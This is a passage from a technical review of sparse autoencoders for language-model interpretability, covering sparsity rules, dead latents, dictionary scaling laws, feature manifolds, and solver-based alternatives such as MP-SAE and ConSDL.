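where p_i(θ_i) is the density of inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and D_i is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on those inputs. When D_i is greater than λ, the latent is worth its cost there, and gradient descent lowers the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the inputs in each batch that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Narrowing the window reduces bias but leaves fewer inputs, which makes the estimate noisier. They used a width of 0.001 after rescaling the activations to a standard size. In code, a straight-through estimator replaces the step's zero derivative with an artificial one. Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the penalty, so the encoder and decoder matrices train on reconstruction error alone, as they do with TopK.

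JumpReLU autoencoders tend to contain a small number of latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and these are usually harder to interpret. TopK has the same problem, and Gated autoencoders have it less. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06 per cent were this frequent. That is at most 78 latents, but 78 of them would contribute about eight or more active latents to the average token. A second drawback is that λ again sets L0 only indirectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest penalising the squared relative distance from a chosen target instead:

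λ(‖z‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²

### Which rule reconstructs best

In published comparisons, all the newer rules beat plain L1, but their ranking relative to each other varies. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall, but they tested an earlier thresholded design that used a different approximate gradient from the JumpReLU method above. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK and consistently better than Gated. Their five raters judged 405 latents and saw no clear difference in interpretability. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0 they tried, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest L0 (k = 16).

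Each method does well in its own paper's experiments, but the models and training lengths differ. Bussmann and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens, while the JumpReLU experiments on Gemma used 8 billion. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers rarely check whether two rules differ by more than two random starts of the same rule, and better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on downstream tasks. The exact ranking of the newer rules therefore probably matters less than avoiding the L1 penalty and choosing a suitable L0, since a wrong L0 can damage the latents.

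### Dead latents

All of these rules can produce dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not activated for 10 million tokens. A latent that is off contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its atom and encoder row get no gradient from the reconstruction error. If it is off on every input, it stops learning and usually stays off. Bad starting weights or too strong a penalty early in training can cause this.

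The problem of dead latents gets worse with width. Anthropic trained one autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were live. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without any remedy, up to 90 per cent of the latents died. A dictionary with that many dead latents takes as much compute to train as a wide one but reconstructs like a much narrower one, which would also distort any measurement of how error falls with width.

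An early remedy for dead latents, from Bricken and colleagues, was resampling, which periodically gives them new weights based on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues used two other remedies. The first is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then train the two matrices separately, so that each latent begins by detecting the same direction that it writes. With independent random initialization, the two directions would be almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. A latent would then mostly add error when active, and training would tend to switch it off.

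The second is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the main reconstruction misses. Among the dead latents only, take those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use their strengths z_dead to reconstruct e:

L_total = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − W_dec z_dead‖²

This trains dead latents on the reconstruction error left by the live ones, until some activate strongly enough to enter the main code. It adds about 10 per cent to the compute needed for training. With both remedies, 7 per cent of the latents, or more than a million, were still dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4.

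JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without resampling, but Gated ones can still have many. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained Gated autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, and up to about 84 per cent of the latents were dead despite regular resampling. A dictionary with few dead latents is not necessarily good, though, because a revived latent may only be fitting noise in the error.

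### Rules in current use

By late 2026, researchers used the L1 penalty mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues. The largest open collections of sparse autoencoders use JumpReLU. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, with more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU because the original sparse autoencoder design struggled to detect features and estimate their strengths at the same time. Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK.

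Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It keeps JumpReLU but addresses both drawbacks above (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The sparsity penalty is quadratic around a target L0, with targets from 10 to 150, and a second penalty applies to latents that are active too often. A strong version of this penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, and training also uses nested Matryoshka losses.

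Smaller projects vary more in the method they use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used JumpReLU, with the same approximate gradients, for autoencoders trained on medical text. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, used BatchTopK because it sets the average L0 directly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used BatchTopK for all its autoencoders and switched to a fixed threshold after training.

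Wieciech and colleagues modified the Gated autoencoder to allow negative activations, so that one latent could represent a pair of opposites, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", that would otherwise need two. With half as many latents, the modified version matched or nearly matched the ordinary one's reconstruction and had far fewer dead latents. But a blind audit rarely found nameable opposite meanings for a latent's two signs, so much of the saving seems to come from assigning unrelated properties to the same latent.

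## Scaling laws and what sets them

After choosing a sparsity rule, researchers must decide how wide to make the dictionary and how long to train it. Large autoencoders take too much compute for trial and error, so researchers train many small ones, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which the loss falls in proportion to n^−a for some constant a, so every doubling of the width n removes the same fraction of the loss. Language model developers plan their training runs in much the same way, but their loss measures the predictions they want, whereas an autoencoder's reconstructions are not needed for their own sake because the original activations are already available.

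### Choosing a width for a given budget

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. They had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss, which was the squared error plus five times the sum of the latents' strengths. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget allows either a wide dictionary with little training or a narrow one with more. They looked for the split with the lowest loss. They warned that the link between the loss and the usefulness of the latents is imperfect and might break down at large enough scale.

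In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. With the best split of each compute budget between latents and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, increasing by a factor of a little more than √10 (about 3.2) for every tenfold increase in compute. The best learning rate fell as the budget grew. Templeton and colleagues used these trends to choose the number of training steps for their largest autoencoder, which had 34 million latents.

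The share of latents that were dead rose with dictionary size, from about 2 per cent at 1 million latents to 35 per cent at 4 million and 65 per cent in the largest dictionary. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

Two autoencoders with almost the same loss can produce quite different codes. Anthropic reported cases where halving the number of latents and training twice as long changed the squared error and the sum of strengths by less than 1 per cent but lowered L0 by 30 per cent.

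### Fixed compute and convergence

Gao and colleagues fitted two laws to autoencoders for GPT-4. The first gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute, whether or not training has finished. This error followed a power law, except in the smallest autoencoders. The second gives the error as a function of width once further training no longer helps.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" calls training to the lowest error for a given compute budget "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, and warns that comparing errors at different widths is not fair. When the number of active latents, k, is fixed, a wider dictionary lets more information through because there are more latents to choose from. Specifying 32 active latents takes about 522 bits when there are 2^20 (about 1 million) to choose from, and about 650 bits when there are 2^24 (about 17 million). Error can therefore be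 expected to fall somewhat even if the extra latents correspond to nothing in the language model. In the limit, an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every direction could reconstruct every activation perfectly with k = 1 while explaining nothing.

The law at convergence has the same problem, but it separates the effect of width from the effect of stopping early. Fitting it requires far more training. The number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, and the largest learning rate that converged fell as 1/√n. A GPT-4 dictionary that is 16 times wider needs a quarter of the learning rate and about six times as many tokens, so training it takes roughly 100 times as much compute. The best learning rate for convergence was also about a quarter of the best one for a fixed compute budget.

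The token rule cannot hold indefinitely, because each token activates only k latents. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than the width, the average latent is active on fewer and fewer training examples. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that each feature has to appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it, which would make the required data proportional to the number of features. The smaller exponents that Gao and colleagues measured may mean that their dictionaries did not yet include features rare enough for this limit to matter.

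Using the wrong learning rate can make a wider dictionary worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On attention outputs, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers, and at one early layer they reconstructed the activations unusually badly. He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries broke stable features into less consistent pieces, but a wide dictionary can always match a narrow one by leaving its extra latents off, so a worse reconstruction points to a problem in training. They used the same learning rate for both widths, whereas the 1/√n rule would halve it for a dictionary four times as wide.

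### The joint law for width and sparsity

At convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the width and the number of active latents together. With their constants for GPT-4, and with ln for the natural logarithm, the normalised reconstruction error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first exponential depends on the dictionary width n. For a fixed k, it is a power law in n with exponent −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k). The second exponential is the irreducible loss, the error that the formula predicts would remain no matter how wide the dictionary became.

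| k | n | Error that falls with width | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2^20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 2^24 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 2^20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 2^24 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 16 times wider lowers the total from 0.36 to 0.30. Quadrupling k instead, at the smaller width, lowers it to 0.28. Width helps more when more latents are active, since its exponent is −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128. At k = 32, reaching a total of 0.25 would take about a billion latents, and no width would bring it below 0.20.

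The values at 2^24 latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the fit. When they substituted its reconstructions for GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The formula also applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends bent sharply at k = 512. At that k, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and the dictionary began to resemble a list of principal components.

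The activations of larger language models are harder to reconstruct. In a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture, with k held at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly with width. Larger models may represent more features. They may also have more features active on each token, in which case holding k at 32 would limit their reconstruction more.

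### The error that width does not remove

Gao and colleagues did not at first expect an irreducible loss, since a dictionary of unlimited width can reconstruct anything. They included a term for it because the formula fitted much worse without one. The term is best understood as describing the widths they tested, over which part of the error hardly changed.

They suggest that some components of activations are less structured than others and take far more latents to reconstruct. To test an extreme case, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with k = 32. The error fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Making the dictionary 16 times wider therefore removes about 10 per cent of the error on noise and about half of the error on activations. If activations were partly noise, the error would fall quickly at first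 and then flatten, as the fitted law does. But anything hard to approximate with a few fixed directions would flatten the curve in the same way, including a real feature with a complicated shape.

### Making width cheaper

One way to reduce this computation is to avoid using the whole dictionary on every token. The decoder already does this, because it needs only the atoms of the active latents. But the encoder has to compute all n pre-activations to find which latents are active, and this takes much of the training time in an optimised implementation.

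*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels et al., 2024) divides the dictionary among several smaller TopK autoencoders, called experts. A small network, the router, computes a probability for each expert and sends the activation only to the most probable one. The model multiplies that expert's output by its probability, which gives the router a gradient. An additional loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts. With 64 experts, encoding takes about a sixty-fourth of the computation that a single autoencoder of the same total width would need.

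On GPT-2 small with k = 32, Switch autoencoders often reached the same error as ordinary TopK autoencoders with about a tenth of the compute, but they had higher error at equal width. Latents in different experts cannot be active together, so a feature that occurs in many kinds of text needs a copy in each expert that handles them. Mudide and colleagues found that between 5 and 10 per cent of atoms in the Switch autoencoders had a nearest neighbour in the dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with none in the ordinary autoencoders.

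The gap at equal width narrowed as the dictionaries grew, so it may matter little at the sizes where saving compute is most important. But the experiments used dictionaries well below those sizes. Switch autoencoders also did worse on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream. Because a dictionary can contain copies of the same direction, its width overstates how many different directions it contains.

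### Latents as a budget

These fits don't explain why the error should follow a power law. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives a power law by treating training as allocating a limited number of latents among features, an idea adapted from a model of how neural networks in general improve with size.

The derivation assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. Neither is strictly true, but together they allow the loss to be split into one term for each feature. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is present, n_i the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i(n_i) the resulting loss when it is present. The total loss is then

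L = p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + …, with n_1 + n_2 + … = n

If every feature is either absent or present with strength 1, a feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. A single latent reconstructs the feature exactly, leaving only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent would not reduce the loss further. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the probability that the feature occurs. The best use of n latents is to give one to each of the n most common features.

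Now number the features from most to least common and suppose that their frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^−(1+α). The part of the loss that width can still remove comes from the features without a latent, and it is proportional to

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ constant × n^−α

The reconstruction loss follows a power law because feature frequencies do. If α = 0.5, a dictionary four times as wide halves this part of the loss. The model does not include k, the number of active latents, so it does not explain why the exponent for GPT-4 depends on k.

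There is good evidence that dictionaries learn common features first. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they checked whether any of the most active latents specifically represented it, and compared the result with how often its name appeared in text like the training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

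A model may therefore represent many things for which no existing dictionary has a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The reconstruction may still contain the missing information, because several broader latents can identify something together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. It is also unclear whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's. The two datasets were similar, so Claude itself may have represented rare concepts less distinctly.

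However, some new latents go to features that a smaller dictionary already covered. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

### Features that absorb many latents

A discrete feature can use only one latent, but a feature manifold may be able to use many. A feature manifold is a feature whose values fill a curve or surface in several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small. A toy calculation shows why extra latents can lower the loss. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each active latent adds λ = 0.1 to the loss. Four latents with decoder directions pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point exactly, but nearly every point needs two of them, so the loss is 0.2.

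The alternative is to tile the circle, with atoms spaced evenly around it and only the nearest one active at each point. This costs 0.1 for the active latent, plus a squared error of sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the point and the atom:

| Atoms around the circle | Average squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

With eight atoms, tiling already does better than the exact solution, and adding more atoms still helps a little. Michaud and colleagues saw the same behaviour in ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle, each active on a short arc. It is not at all clear that dozens of narrow latents describe the circle better than a few broad ones.

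On a circle the gains soon run out, but on surfaces with more dimensions they last much longer, because it takes many more atoms to halve the distance between neighbours. To study this case, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every feature's loss falls as n_i^−β. The best allocation is then the one where an additional latent would help every feature equally, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. The benefit of another latent for feature i is proportional to p_i n_i^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives

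n_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)), and so to i^−s, with s = (1+α)/(1+β)

If α is smaller than β, s is less than 1. The number of features with at least one latent then grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^−α, as it does for discrete features.

If β is smaller than α, s is greater than 1, and the sum of i^−s over all features is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The rarest feature to receive a latent is the one for which n_i has dropped to about 1, which gives

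number of features found, proportional to n^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, this exponent is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A dictionary 1,000 times wider finds only about 250 times as many features, and in a very wide dictionary the most common feature takes up about 22 per cent of the latents. The loss falls as n^−0.2 instead of n^−0.5. This is still a clean power law, so no one could tell from the curve that most new latents were going to features the dictionary already covered.

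A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an allocation in which only the most common feature could be tiled and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. Of 100 million latents, about 97 million went to that manifold, and the dictionary learned only 3 million features.

### Whether real autoencoders tile

Nobody knows α or β for a real language model, and existing measurements do not show which is smaller. In the allocation model, the loss exponent is the smaller of the two, so fitting a scaling law does not show whether that exponent is α or β. The model also implies that the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as n^−(1+α) in the regime where α is smaller and as n^−(1+β) in the regime where β is smaller. The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found fell roughly as 1/n, which would fit a small value of either, so it does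 not identify the regime.

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope autoencoders. They ranked the latents by how often each was active and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because by their own definition the slope should be −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model does not allow. Their other estimate uses the exponents of language models' own scaling laws, 0.07 and 0.34, on the speculative assumption that language models also learn features in order of frequency. For β, they trained autoencoders on points from the surfaces of spheres and measured a β of about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. These estimates of α and β would put real autoencoders in the regime where tiling dominates, but only if real features resembled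 hollow spheres.

Sparse autoencoders probably do not tile harmfully in practice. All points on a hollow sphere are the same distance from the origin, so the feature always has the same strength. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic. When they let the distance range from 0.5 to 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, like the four atoms in the circle example. They call this probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

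The encoder may explain this result. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If all points lie on one circle, such a boundary can cut off a short arc. If their distances from the origin vary, a boundary that cuts off a short arc of the nearer points cuts off a much longer arc of the farther ones, so no latent can be limited to a narrow range of directions. TopK compares latents with one another, with the same result at every distance, so it might still allow tiling, but the toy experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU.

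Dictionaries that tile a low-dimensional manifold should contain many latents whose directions are almost parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few in Gemma Scope autoencoders for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In an autoencoder with 262,000 latents, they examined the small group whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and all of those neighbours were dead. Autoencoders for Inception-v1, an image model, had many more near-parallel latents, though some could be duplicates. There is little evidence so far that tiling takes up much of the width of language-model dictionaries, at least for features with few dimensions.

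### Why layers differ

The GPT-4 law describes a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of law to each of the 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope. Reconstruction was hardest in the middle layers. The exponent for width was high at the first layers, dropped in the middle and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value.

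Zaher and colleagues attribute these differences to the shape of the set of activations at each layer, focusing on its intrinsic dimension and curvature. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a typical activation and still be among other activations. Curvature is how quickly the set bends away from a flat patch fitted around one point. They estimate curvature by fitting a flat patch to the point's 30 nearest activations and another to its 200 nearest, then measuring how much more of the variation the larger patch misses.

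Intrinsic dimension and curvature predicted a layer's exponent better than its position in the model did. In the strictest test, Zaher and colleagues held out a block of adjacent layers, discarded the layers next to it, and predicted the block's exponents from the remaining layers. A regression on the two properties explained 83 per cent of the variation in one model and 96 per cent in the other. Every formula based on depth alone did worse, including flexible curves that had fitted the training layers well.

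However, the exponent is hard to interpret because most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, too few to separate the rate of improvement from an irreducible loss. In the GPT-4 law at k = 32, the part of the error that depends on width falls as n^−0.16. Calculating the exponent from only the total errors at 2^20 and 2^24, 0.36 and 0.30, and assuming no irreducible loss would give −0.06. A layer can therefore appear to improve slowly with width either because its rate is low or because much of its error barely changes.

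To separate the two, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and independently chosen amounts of curvature. They trained TopK autoencoders on each, with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. For manifolds of seven or more dimensions, the two properties had distinct effects:

| Share of variation explained by | Rate of improvement with width | Error left at 4,096 latents |
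|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The autoencoders reconstructed the completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is expected because any 32 active atoms span a flat space of at most 32 dimensions, which is more than enough for a flat set of 16 or fewer. A curved set deviates from that space by an amount that grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point of contact. More atoms shorten these distances, but a high-dimensional set needs far more atoms to shorten them noticeably.

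The evidence about the remaining error is more limited for real activations. Only six layers have autoencoders at enough widths to estimate an irreducible loss. Within each model, the estimated loss was higher in layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. The Gemma Scope autoencoders also received different amounts of training at different widths, so the fits describe those autoencoders as trained rather than performance at convergence. Zaher and colleagues do not claim that the remaining error would persist at infinite width.

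High measured curvature also does not prove that a layer contains curved features. If every feature were a single direction and only a few were active at a time, the activations would lie on many flat pieces, one for each combination of active features. A neighbourhood of 200 activations could easily cover several pieces even if a neighbourhood of 30 covered only one, and the estimate would then show curvature although every feature was straight. Applying the same measure to artificial activations built entirely from sparse, straight features would show how large this effect is. The 150 manifolds do not test it, because each is a single smooth surface.

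## Solving for the code input by input instead of training an encoder

Every autoencoder in these scaling studies computes its codes in a single pass through a trained encoder. Its reconstruction error therefore comes from both the limits of the dictionary and the mistakes of the encoder, and a fitted scaling law cannot separate the two. Some researchers think that only the dictionary is worth learning, and that the codes should come from solving an optimisation problem for each activation, as Olshausen and Field did for patches of photographs. FISTA or a similar solver can do this, but it needs many passes over the dictionary instead of one.

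Better codes would be useful in themselves, since people read and edit the codes. They could also improve the dictionary. Each training step moves an atom in the direction of the remaining error, by an amount proportional to its latent's strength, so inaccurate strengths move atoms in the wrong direction.

### What a single pass cannot do

In the two-dimensional example, an encoder whose rows were the three atoms gave the first latent a strength of 1.5 on the activation 2·d1 + d2, when the correct strength was 2. A row w that gives the right strength for d1 whether or not d2 is active must have w·d1 = 1 and w·d2 = 0. Since d3 = −d1 − d2, w·d3 must then be −1. This row correctly gives 2 for 2·d1 + d2, but it gives 1 for 2·d1 + d3, where the correct strength is also 2. No row that gives the right strength for d1 alone works for both activations, even though each has only one non-negative code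 with at most two active latents.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-layer encoder always has this problem when there are more features than dimensions. They assume that any combination of up to k features can occur, with k at least 2, and that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, so a good enough solver could recover every code.

The main step of the proof assumes that an encoder recovers every code exactly and derives a contradiction. When feature i is active alone, the pre-activation of latent i must equal the feature's strength. When feature j becomes active too, that pre-activation must stay the same. Pre-activations depend linearly on the true strengths, so feature j must contribute exactly zero to latent i. This holds for every pair, so the n × n matrix from true strengths to pre-activations is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, and therefore has rank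 n. But the encoder receives the strengths only through an activation of m numbers, so the rank can be at most m, which is smaller than n.

An offset does not help, because it adds the same amount whether or not feature j is active. TopK and JumpReLU do not help either, because they leave the strengths of active latents unchanged.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, so it does not imply that errors on typical activations are large. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder finds the right active latents with high probability, if the codes are random and training starts near the true dictionary. The theorem also does not cover multilayer encoders, such as LISTA.

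To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional activations from 16 features, with three active at a time. They scored codes by matching each feature to a latent and averaging the correlation between their strengths. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard one-layer encoder. The highest score came from starting with the one-layer encoder's codes and improving them for each input. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding produced codes more than 10 per cent better than the other methods. Sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer both learned dictionaries about 10 per cent better than the standard autoencoder's, which supports the idea that better codes improve the dictionary.

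The results were less favourable to sparse coding on a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small, using a standard encoder, a deeper encoder and an iterative solver. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict which examples would activate each latent. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for the standard encoder and the solver, and 0.83 for the deeper encoder. The solver also had a higher reconstruction error than the standard encoder, 0.070 against 0.061, though with about half as many active latents. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the solver badly.

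They also take the deeper encoder's score as evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a powerful encoder would find features the language model cannot use. This evidence is weak, because a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation.

### Picking latents one at a time

MP-SAE (Costa et al., 2025) is a compromise between a single pass and a full solver. It uses matching pursuit as its encoder, setting each latent's strength to the inner product between that latent's atom and the part of the activation still unexplained. Every step except the choice of atom is an ordinary network operation, so gradients can flow back through the whole sequence and train the dictionary.

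Matching pursuit reduces double counting. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the activation is twice the first plus once the second. An encoder whose rows are the atoms gives them strengths of 2.6 and 2.2, because each strength includes part of the other atom's contribution. Matching pursuit also gives the first atom 2.6, but it subtracts that atom's contribution before computing the second strength, which comes out to 0.64. The correct strengths are 2 and 1. The first stays too high and the second too low because matching pursuit never revises a strength after setting it.

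MP-SAE also cannot switch a latent off once it has selected it, so an early wrong choice affects all later ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues prefer FISTA because it adjusts all strengths at every iteration and can reverse its earlier choices. But they say MP-SAE naturally exposes hierarchy, because it tends to select a broad feature first and finer ones afterwards.

In simulations by Choi and colleagues, MP-SAE recovered dictionaries of 6,144 equally common atoms almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the true atoms. With 9,216 atoms, the average dropped to 0.17, about what matching two unrelated dictionaries would give in 768 dimensions. MP-SAE also needs more computation as the number of active latents grows, since each one takes a separate step.

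### ConSDL: a full solver throughout training

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues published in October 2026, has no encoder. Each training step uses FISTA to solve for the codes of a batch of activations, given the current dictionary W. FISTA starts from a code of zeros and runs for a fixed number of iterations, usually 30, to minimize the familiar objective of squared error plus λ times the sum of strengths.

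The second stage removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes. ConSDL keeps the set of active latents that FISTA found and adjusts only their strengths, to minimise

½‖x − Wz − b‖²

where b is a learned offset, the strengths stay non-negative, and all other latents stay at zero. In the plane with λ = 0.1, FISTA's code for 2·d1 + d2 is (1.8, 0.8, 0), and refitting turns it into (2, 1, 0). The difference affects the dictionary as well. With the shrunken code, the remaining error is 0.2·d1 + 0.2·d2. A gradient step on this input would rotate d1 and d2 towards each other, although both are already correct. With the refitted code, the error is zero and the atoms stay where they are.

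The third stage discourages redundant atoms. For each atom active on an input, ConSDL finds the most similar other atom active on that input. If their cosine similarity s is above a margin μ, the pair adds (s − μ)² to a penalty, which ConSDL averages over all such pairs. The implementation uses a version that rises more steeply as s approaches 1. Similar atoms that are never active together are not penalized.

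Finally, ConSDL holds the codes fixed and takes a gradient step on the dictionary and the offset, using the squared error plus a constant times the similarity penalty. It then rescales each atom to length one and moves to the next batch.

### Recovery and consistency

Independent training runs of the same autoencoder can end in different dictionaries, and ConSDL's main purpose is to reduce this disagreement. Choi and colleagues measure it by pairing each atom in one run with an atom in another, choosing the one-to-one pairing π that gives the highest total similarity. Decoder cosine similarity is the average over the pairs:

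DCS = (1/n) · Σ cos(d_j, d′_π(j))

Here d_j is an atom from the first run and d′_π(j) is its partner from the second. Coefficient correlation, usually abbreviated MCC, uses the same pairs. For each pair it takes the Pearson correlation between the two latents' strengths across many inputs, and then averages over the pairs. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so shrinking all of a latent's strengths by the same factor does not lower it. Both measures can also score how well a run recovers a known true dictionary, with that dictionary taking the place of the second run.

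The simulations of Choi and colleagues covered 16 settings, which differed in the number of true atoms and in how unequal their frequencies were. ConSDL's dictionary recovery never fell below 0.92, nor its coefficient correlation below 0.90. The extremes show how much harder the task became for the other methods:

| True atoms | Frequencies | ConSDL: dictionary, codes | Best alternative: dictionary, codes |
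|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equal | 1.00, 1.00 | MP-SAE: 0.99, 0.89 |
| 3,072 | Proportional to 1/rank | 0.94, 0.93 | TopK: 0.75, 0.58 |
| 12,288 | Equal | 0.98, 0.94 | ReLU: 0.37, 0.16 |
| 12,288 | Proportional to 1/rank | 0.92, 0.90 | TopK: 0.36, 0.14 |

In the settings with the most unequal frequencies, ConSDL used between 103 and 128 active latents per input, about twice the true number of 60, so its codes included many features that were not in the input. The simulations also suited its similarity penalty, because the true atoms were nearly perpendicular and features occurred independently. If a language model has similar features that often occur together, the same penalty could push correct atoms apart.

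Across all methods and settings in the simulations, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the ground truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. These correlations are the main reason to measure agreement on real activations. But dictionaries can agree with each other without matching the true one. In one setting with 6,144 atoms and unequal frequencies, the dictionaries from MP-SAE's runs had a similarity of 0.64 to each other but only 0.25 to the true dictionary. The correlation between their coefficients was only 0.10, which would have revealed the failure.

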